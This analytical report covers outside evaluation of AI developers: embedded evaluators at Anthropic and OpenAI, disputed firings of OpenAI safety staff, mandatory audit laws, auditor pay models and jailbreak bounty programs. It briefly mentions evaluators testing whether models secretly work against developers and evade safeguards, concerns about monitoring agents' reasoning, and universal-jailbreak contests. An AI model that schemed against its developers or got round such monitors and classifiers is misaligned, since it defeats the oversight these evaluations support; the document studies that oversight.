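The third evaluator, Faculty, is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025.

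| | METR | SecureBio | Faculty (Accenture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | Reviews one chapter of a risk report | Tests models and their safeguards |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Narrow | More limited than METR's, with details unsettled at the September announcement |
| Publication | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Needs Anthropic's approval | More limited than METR's |
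| Money | Takes no payment, but receives free access and tokens | Nonprofit; Anthropic has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves | Anthropic pays directly |
| Other business with Anthropic | None reported | None reported | Joint business group with Accenture |

Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may be less dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator that relies on fees. But unlike METR, it has other business with Anthropic to protect. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". A harsh report from Faculty would be strong evidence that the arrangement works, but a mild one would be hard to interpret because readers could not tell whether Faculty had found few problems or had held some back.

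### What evaluators asked for

Well before the talks started, METR was helping to define what developers should disclose. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show how rigorous their evaluations are. At that point the standard focused on chemical and biological weapons. A common standard helps in negotiations because the evaluator can cite a rule that others also follow instead of making its own demand.

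In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for embedding. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions include independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, protection from retaliation, and no other significant commercial business between embedded evaluators and the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet the last condition.

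METR made its own proposal on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. The proposal asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. METR's terms at Anthropic meet much of what it proposed. METR said in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

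Private interviews may be the hardest of these conditions to secure. A company can promise not to punish an evaluator, but interviews also require employees who are willing to talk, and those employees have more to lose than the evaluator does.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

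Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI told them it was firing them over their contact with outside evaluators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

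OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further but did not make the details public.

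The public evidence does not show who is right. The three and OpenAI each have an interest in their own version, and OpenAI may also have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. But the dispute can deter other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer whom METR asks about an incident now has to guess how much she can explain before it counts as mishandling information, and OpenAI has not explained where its former employees crossed that line. This raises her estimate of q, the chance of retaliation in the participation condition. Wang drew the same conclusion, writing that those who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three also said their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, but nobody has measured it.

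Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for what it calls a first phase. ITPro lists their tasks in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

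- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps in them.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

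The most detailed public terms are Apollo's, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI can also restrict access to some information for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

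Under a further clause, Apollo cannot publish anything based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings. The rule could stop Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact. But an employee who wants to report something damaging knows that OpenAI may have to confirm it first, and a request for confirmation could help OpenAI identify her.

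These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, since Apollo can at least discuss redactions. thezvi thinks they still fall short of what Altman promised, because the engagements are short, evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All three dismissed employees also criticized the agreements. Balesni recalled watching evaluators bargain with OpenAI over small improvements and asking colleagues why the evaluators had to, when Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

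OpenAI describes the agreements as a starting point. It says that norms for this kind of work do not exist yet, and that it developed the rules with input from the evaluators to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. After their initial assessment, OpenAI and Transluce plan a second one in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks.

### What the restrictions cost

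Developers say they require approval and redaction of evaluators' reports because the reports could give away trade secrets. Anthropic adds that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate. Evaluators object that the information a company most wants to protect can be the information readers need to judge a risk. For instance, a description of how a model was trained might explain why it misbehaves but also help a competitor copy it.

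In its report on AI research at Anthropic, METR found that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in research. Parts of the report were redacted, and a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic why. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the information to the committee either, though White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

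An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that, when drafting and redacting, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. This is unusually direct evidence of the pressure that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes. A contract that guarantees editorial independence would not remove that pressure.

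Evaluators do not always lose access when they criticize a company bluntly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR told Anthropic that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the report's analytical rigor. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had reason to want a credible critic.

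**Observation by company staff.** Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work. The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They could also worry about theft from the evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The objection to observation is that people speak less freely in front of a colleague who may report back. An escort who stays in the room would also be hard to reconcile with METR's request for private interviews.

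METR already does some of the work needed to reassure developers. It says in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that outside experts advise it on security, that it runs tests and audits at least once a year, and that it periodically reviews who has access to what. A small university group would struggle to match this before its first visit.

The companies also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The aim is again to protect secrets, and this rule would do so more directly than an escort, since a person cannot forget what she has read. METR has agreements with both companies, so it would need two teams that could not fill in for each other, or twelve people in total if it sent as many to OpenAI as to Anthropic. The rule would also make it harder for one person to notice that two companies share a weakness.

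METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. On the original schedule, they would have written their report without those transcripts. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI will last six weeks. OpenAI seems to keep engagements short because it is still trying out the method. That is sensible for a pilot, but it makes the results weaker evidence that a company is safe, because an evaluator who finds nothing in six weeks may have run out of time.

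Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services and offers no data, but more access does produce more to read, so an evaluator with a fixed number of staff can gain access without examining a larger share of the company. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and banks do not choose them.

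### Whether refusing poor terms improves them

An evaluator that can do without a developer's offer can hold out for a better one. Suppose, with invented values again, that embedded work with free publication has a net value of 2 to an evaluator (the left side of the participation condition), and that a clause giving the developer approval over its reports reduces this to 0. An evaluator with secure grants could spend the time on its own research, which is worth 1 (U = 1), so it accepts the offer without the clause and refuses the one with it. An evaluator with no other income would have to lay off staff if it refused (U = −1), so it accepts both. A developer that knows this has to drop the clause only for the evaluator with grants.

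The outcome at Anthropic fits this pattern, since METR has its own money and publishes without approval. But there is no mention in the reports of METR refusing an offer, and other explanations are plausible. Amodei had publicly promised publication without editorial control, so it would have been embarrassing to insist on that control, and the public had learned from the open letter what to look for. Reuters published its story only after the talks had begun to change, so the article cannot have started the shift, though reporters' questions might have contributed.

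Anthropic's own explanation is that it gives evaluators it already knows more freedom than new ones. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before October. SecureBio's case could help show whether familiarity or bargaining power matters more. If Anthropic moves SecureBio to a higher tier after the current review, without any change in SecureBio's finances, familiarity probably matters more.

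METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that funding alone does not get an evaluator the terms it wants. In the summer, METR accepted terms under which it could not independently disclose redactions, and said it expected more openness in future evaluations. In November, with the same funding that had supported its work at Anthropic, it agreed to a narrower assessment than it had proposed. It had asked to analyze internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, but OpenAI limited the first phase to a single training run. METR may have judged a narrow assessment better than none, as the participation condition predicts when an evaluator cares a great deal about the outcome (a large B). The developer knows that an organization that exists to reduce the risks of AI finds it hard to walk away, even when it can pay its staff.

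The developer also has something to lose if talks fail. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside assessors to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. An assessor can do little to build trust if nobody believes it, so a respected evaluator has some leverage as long as the developer cannot easily replace it. OpenAI signed with four organizations at once. An evaluator that holds out loses much of its leverage if other capable evaluators accept narrow terms, so evaluators have a practical reason to agree on minimum conditions before they negotiate separately.

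## Private auditors under mandatory audit laws

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A law can remove that choice by requiring developers to be audited, but it does not oblige any particular firm to do the work. Legislators who require audits assume that guaranteed demand will bring in enough competent auditors. New York City's audit requirement for hiring software has been a test of this assumption since July 2023. The first American law to require audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, requires them starting in 2028.

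### New York City's test

Local Law 144 lets employers and employment agencies use software to score or screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, but the law doesn't require the employer to stop using it, however low the ratios are.

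The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no license or registration, so almost anyone else can enter the market.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that an applicant could find.

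The other 95% may still have complied with the law, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgment or weigh heavily in it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer without a report may use no such tool, consider its tool exempt or be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much auditing was done, because several employers can rely on one audit of a vendor's product.

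*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law. Most companies considered their tools exempt, after industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study distinguishes four kinds of auditor, each selling different services.

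So the law did attract auditors, but they seem to have lacked clients and data. The interviews cannot show how many firms considered the work and decided against it, because everyone interviewed was already involved.

Weak enforcement probably kept demand for audits low. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's own staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An employer who expects nobody to check has little reason to pay for an audit, and a firm that trains staff for this market may never earn the money back.

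### What Illinois and California ask of auditors

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

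Law firms describe the audit's scope slightly differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the act. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say it covers the part of the act on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. On either reading, the auditor reports on whether the company complies, which is easier to defend than a conclusion that its models are safe.

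Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the fee cannot depend on the results. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

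California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and methods, and designated IVOs will have to report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

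SB 813 does not require any company to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits that the law covers, according to the legislative summary published by CalMatters. They will pay an annual fee, and the public will be able to report them for misconduct.

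| Law | Who must undergo an audit | Who may audit | Main test of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | Any independent auditor | No part in the tool and no job with or stake in the employer or vendor |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | An independent third party with technical competence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other |
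| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors can apply for designation as IVOs | No operational dependence, and no fee tied to the result |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors, for covered audits from 2029 | Standards for independence and integrity |

Illinois therefore creates demand for audits but keeps no list of approved auditors. California will have two lists but will not itself create demand, so firms that apply there are counting on later laws to do so. One policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". But Illinois covers only the largest developers, so even there an auditor will have few possible clients and will find it hard to replace one it offends.

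None of these laws gives auditors much protection if they get something wrong. Under SB 813, failing to comply with one of the bill's standards does not by itself create liability, but an IVO can still be sued on other grounds. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives a company a modest reason to buy an audit, but it also means the auditor could be called as a witness.

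Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare these laws with other American laws and proposals. They list no legal protection for auditors among the main provisions in Illinois. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make independent verification organizations immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Connecticut protects the companies being verified. Those that pass verification in its pilot program can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

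### Why a firm may turn the work down

A firm that could do these audits may still decline because of the liability risk. Suppose, using invented figures, an audit earns a fee of $1 million, costs $700,000 to do, and carries a 1% chance of a $50 million claim over a wrong conclusion. The expected loss from the claim is $500,000, so the firm would lose $200,000 on average and should refuse. If a law capped the claim at $10 million, the expected loss would fall to $100,000 and the firm would gain $200,000 on average.

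The full immunity in the federal draft could attract even more auditors, but it would also remove one reason to do the work well, and some might shirk. A liability cap or compulsory insurance would leave auditors with more to lose from careless work.

Ema and colleagues, whose Japanese study group included several Deloitte employees, give the example of a rejected job applicant who claims unfair discrimination and might seek compensation from the auditor as well as the employer. An auditor can confirm only that a hiring tool meets the chosen definition of fairness within set limits, but the public may take a favorable audit to mean that the tool is free of bias. A tool can meet one common definition of fairness and fail another. A tool that keeps learning from new data may also change after the audit.

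Auditors who follow an accepted standard can cite it in their defense if a conclusion turns out to be wrong. Ema and colleagues found in September 2023 that there were no general standards for AI audits, so auditors had to design their own procedures. Three years later, Kalkar and colleagues could cite international standards for assessing the impact of AI systems and for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. But they still found no established way to show that an evaluator is competent or that a testing method is valid. Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards and best practices, but because of these gaps, the first auditors can't be sure what a court would expect of them.

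An audit team needs people who understand auditing, machine learning, the law and the relevant industry. Kalkar and colleagues say qualified evaluators are few and closely connected to the staff of frontier companies, and they want tighter rules on independence. Nobody should assess a company in which they or a close relative hold shares, and IVOs should not sell advice to the companies they assess.

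The case for these rules is strong, but they also discourage people and firms from becoming auditors. Former employees of AI companies often have the right experience, but many own shares. A large consulting firm might earn more by advising a developer than by auditing it, and the ban on advice would stop it from doing both. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 mentions amendments to restrict people from moving between auditors and the companies they audit. If auditors can't later take a job at a developer, auditing has to pay more to attract the same people.

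An auditor with too little access to information cannot support a conclusion but may still be held responsible for it. Illinois's law handles this better than New York City's because it requires developers to give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish. Disputes about what is necessary seem likely, and Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle them. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. This would stop companies from passing an audit by withholding information and spare auditors from guessing.

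Legal access does not help auditors if the information cannot be found. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's auditors asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an automated system. The agency relied on an outside developer for such requests and did not supply credible, complete data in time, which delayed later audits. Ema and colleagues expect similar problems when a product contains parts from several vendors, and add that it may be unclear who should pay to audit them all.

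Raising audit fees would offset some of these burdens, but Ema and colleagues warn that companies might then stop using AI for recruitment because the audit would cost more than the tool is worth. Frontier developers could afford much higher fees, so cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law than to New York City's.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on experience in other industries but, like Ema and colleagues, they do not count firms that turned down an audit.

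### Pay that auditors lose if they miss something

Under some proposals, the government would go further and license private companies to regulate AI developers. It would set targets, and each developer would have to choose one of these competing regulators to check whether it meets them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay such regulators so that they make an effort.

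A regulator moves first and chooses to be diligent, investing in good staff and tools, or lax. In the main example, a diligent regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a lax one never does. A diligent regulator loses 1 before any government payment, while a lax one breaks even.

AI companies see how much effort the regulator makes before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when the regulator is diligent. Two companies race to bring a new ability to market. In the example, skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but creates a 60% risk of disaster.

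Under a lax regulator, a company whose rival is safe can expect to gain about 60 units by being unsafe and 49 by being safe. A diligent regulator slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one, which cuts the expected gain from being unsafe to about 44, less than the company can expect from being safe.

The government cannot observe a regulator's effort directly, and a flat payment to every regulator would not change which choice earns more. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of conditional payment, each worth 1.2 in the example. A "bounty" is paid only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company.

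| Companies' behavior | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty discourages regulators from being diligent, although it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies that see a diligent regulator become safe, so the regulator has spent money on good tools and has nobody to catch. It earns −1 and would do better to be lax. A bigger bounty would not solve this, since a regulator collects nothing from safe companies.

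With vigilant pay, a diligent regulator keeps the payment when its presence makes companies behave, and earns 0.2. If it became lax, the companies in the last row would turn unsafe, it would miss them, and it would lose the payment. So the regulator makes an effort to avoid losing its pay after a miss. For this to work, the payment g must satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where r_l and r_h are the profits of a lax and a diligent regulator before the payment, and p_l is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because a regulator has to catch both unsafe companies to keep its pay. In the example, g must be greater than 1. If lax regulators caught unsafe companies half the time, it would have to be greater than 1.33.

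Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitate whoever earns more. Under bounties, regulators end up lax and companies stay unsafe. Vigilant pay makes many regulators diligent, but not all, because once companies are safe out of habit, a lax regulator gets 1.2 for doing nothing (top row of the table). Some regulators then stop trying, and unsafe behavior can return.

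The scheme also depends on the government finding out what regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a public body that can monitor AI companies itself. A government without the expertise to do so could not tell when to take back a payment.

Bova and colleagues assume that regulators take part, so they do not test whether any would enter the market. They set what a regulator could earn elsewhere at zero, the same as a lax regulator's profit, and say that this simplification is unlikely to hold. They also acknowledge that private firms may not like a business in which one missed violation could threaten the whole company.

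Suppose instead that a capable firm could earn 0.5 in some other business. Under vigilant pay, it would earn at most 0.2 from diligent auditing, so it would stay out. While companies are still unsafe, it would lose 0.57 and be even less willing to enter. Even in the better case, the payment would have to exceed 1.5 to attract the firm, and would have to be higher still if the firm dislikes risk.

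However, Bova and colleagues find that very large payments keep regulators investing even where strict enforcement does more harm than good. A separate payment that the regulator keeps whatever happens could avoid this. With an extra 0.4, a diligent regulator would earn 0.6 from companies that respond to its effort and would enter the market, while a lax one would earn 0.4 from the same companies and stay out. Neither would enter a market where companies are always unsafe, so the government might have to pay more at the start.

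### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Illinois lets developers choose their auditors. This costs the state little and allows an audit firm to refuse a client it considers too risky. But developers might not rehire an auditor known for harsh reports, even though the law bans fees that depend on the result. Strict firms therefore have less reason to enter the market than lenient ones, so letting developers choose can tilt the pool of auditors toward leniency before any audit takes place.

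A regulator, rather than the company, could choose the auditor or do the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to check. In aviation, public bodies develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

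Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public oversight, and the authorities would appoint them from a pool based on their expertise. The study did not measure which systems work best. Public testing would need fewer private volunteers, but a large jurisdiction might have to hire hundreds of people from the same limited supply of experts.

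Kalkar and colleagues prefer a common fund, into which developers would pay compulsory fees on a sliding scale. A fund administrator, independent of the companies and the IVOs, would invite bids and choose among qualified IVOs by competition or rotation. A company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose its own. The fund would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, regardless of what the IVO found.

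American companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors. These fees are a good precedent for collecting money for AI audits but a weaker one for assigning auditors, because companies still hire their own financial auditors.

An IVO that did poor work would have to repeat it at its own expense and could lose new assignments. This resembles vigilant pay, but it penalizes poor work rather than every missed danger, so it should deter fewer firms. The fund would also give grants to new entrants. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field, so they are not neutral on this point, and their proposal is untested for AI.

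The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant normally chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of an alternative.

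The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the trial's 473 plants to the new system. Under this system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians took new measurements at some of the plants to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

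This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on the client for work may report what the client wants, and that a different system can prevent it. Because the trial introduced the changes together, it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the checks. AI audits are also harder to check, because a second auditor may have good reasons to use another method and reach a different answer, whereas a second technician can measure the same chimney.

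The trial measured honesty and pollution but didn't test whether firms would be willing to enter the audit market. Its auditors were already in business, and the smoke tests they performed were well established. Assigning auditors to clients might attract firms that had refused to write unduly favorable reports, or deter firms that want to choose their clients. Illinois could start collecting evidence in 2028 by asking developers how many auditors they approached, how many declined and what fees the rest requested.

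## Bounties for finding flaws in AI systems

Unlike an audit firm, which can agree on a fee before it starts work, a bounty hunter learns only afterwards whether they will be paid, and most get nothing. The developer benefits because it can let many people try and pay the ones who find something, instead of having to pick the right overseer in advance.

### How a bounty works

A developer announces who may enter, which flaws are in scope (eligible for a reward) and how much a valid finding earns. Entrants test the system and send in reports. A judge, usually the developer itself, decides which reports are valid.

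OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI took applications from April 23 and also invited biology testers it already trusted. Entrants had to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's test questions about biological dangers. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could choose to award smaller sums for partial success. A non-disclosure agreement covered entrants' prompts, the model's replies, any findings and all communications.

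Software companies have paid bounties for reports of security flaws for years, but paying for reports of bad chatbot answers is newer. No tech company had a formal process for it in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic already rewarded some researchers by invitation, though, and it began taking applications that month, as its *Model safety bug bounty* explains.

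### Anthropic's two bounties

Anthropic has published fairly full figures for two bounties that tested a new safeguard on its model Claude. According to the research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 800 people applied for the first, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Those invited had two months to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

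Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts only 183 of the people Anthropic invited as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the safeguard blocked at least three of those. The rest, more than half of those invited, did little or nothing even though they had applied, and Anthropic does not explain why.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would have earned up to $15,000. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, presumably mostly for partial results. Nearly $3,000 of this went to entrants who answered a survey about their hours, at $50 per response. Using the survey and usage logs, the paper estimates that entrants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. On the central estimate, they averaged about $20 an hour.

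Anthropic opened the second bounty, a public challenge with eight questions, on February 3, 2025, without a prize. Two days later it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. In all, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the challenge. Most of Anthropic's figures cover only the 339 who passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours, or 11 hours each, while the others averaged about half an hour.

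Four entrants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. An automated grader based on Claude judged the answers, and Anthropic then judged one jailbreak clearly universal and one borderline. Anthropic paid all four entrants anyway, adding $25,000 to the $30,000 it had promised. The grader made few mistakes, and Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions.

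### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has published much less about turnout. Its first biology bounty, in July 2025, offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts (OpenAI, *Bio bug bounty*, 2025). It repeated these terms in late summer (OpenAI, *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI made the program permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

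In that announcement, OpenAI did not explain the increase or report how many people entered the earlier rounds, how long they worked or whether anyone won. It could publish this information without revealing any dangerous prompts. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether doubling the prize attracts more testers.

### Public events at DEF CON

DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, has hosted two large public events for testing AI models. In 2023, each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The event had 2,244 participants and models from eight developers, according to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. If each participant had one session, they spent at most 1,870 hours in total, and they made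 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today reports that the organizers judged 76% of attempts to produce faulty math to be successful, but only 45% of attempts to produce legal misinformation.

*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the 2024 event "less flashy and more procedural". Entrants had to show that one model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, fell short of its own documentation. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people produced 200 reports in two days. The judges, who came from the institute and its partner in the safety program, awarded $7,400 of the $10,000 available, including $2,350 to one security engineer.

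Judging was hard work. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific argument that needs its own small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the entrant had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

| Program | Who could enter | Entrants | Hours | Paid | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited bounty | Selected applicants | 405 invited, 183 active | About 4,720 | $95,000 | No universal jailbreak |
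| Anthropic, public challenge, 2025 | Anyone | 13,960, of whom 339 passed a question | Over 10,000, of which 3,700 by the 339 | $55,000 | 4 complete passes, 1 clearly universal |
| OpenAI, biology bounties, 2025–26 | Selected applicants and invited experts | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given (top prize now $50,000) | No figure given |
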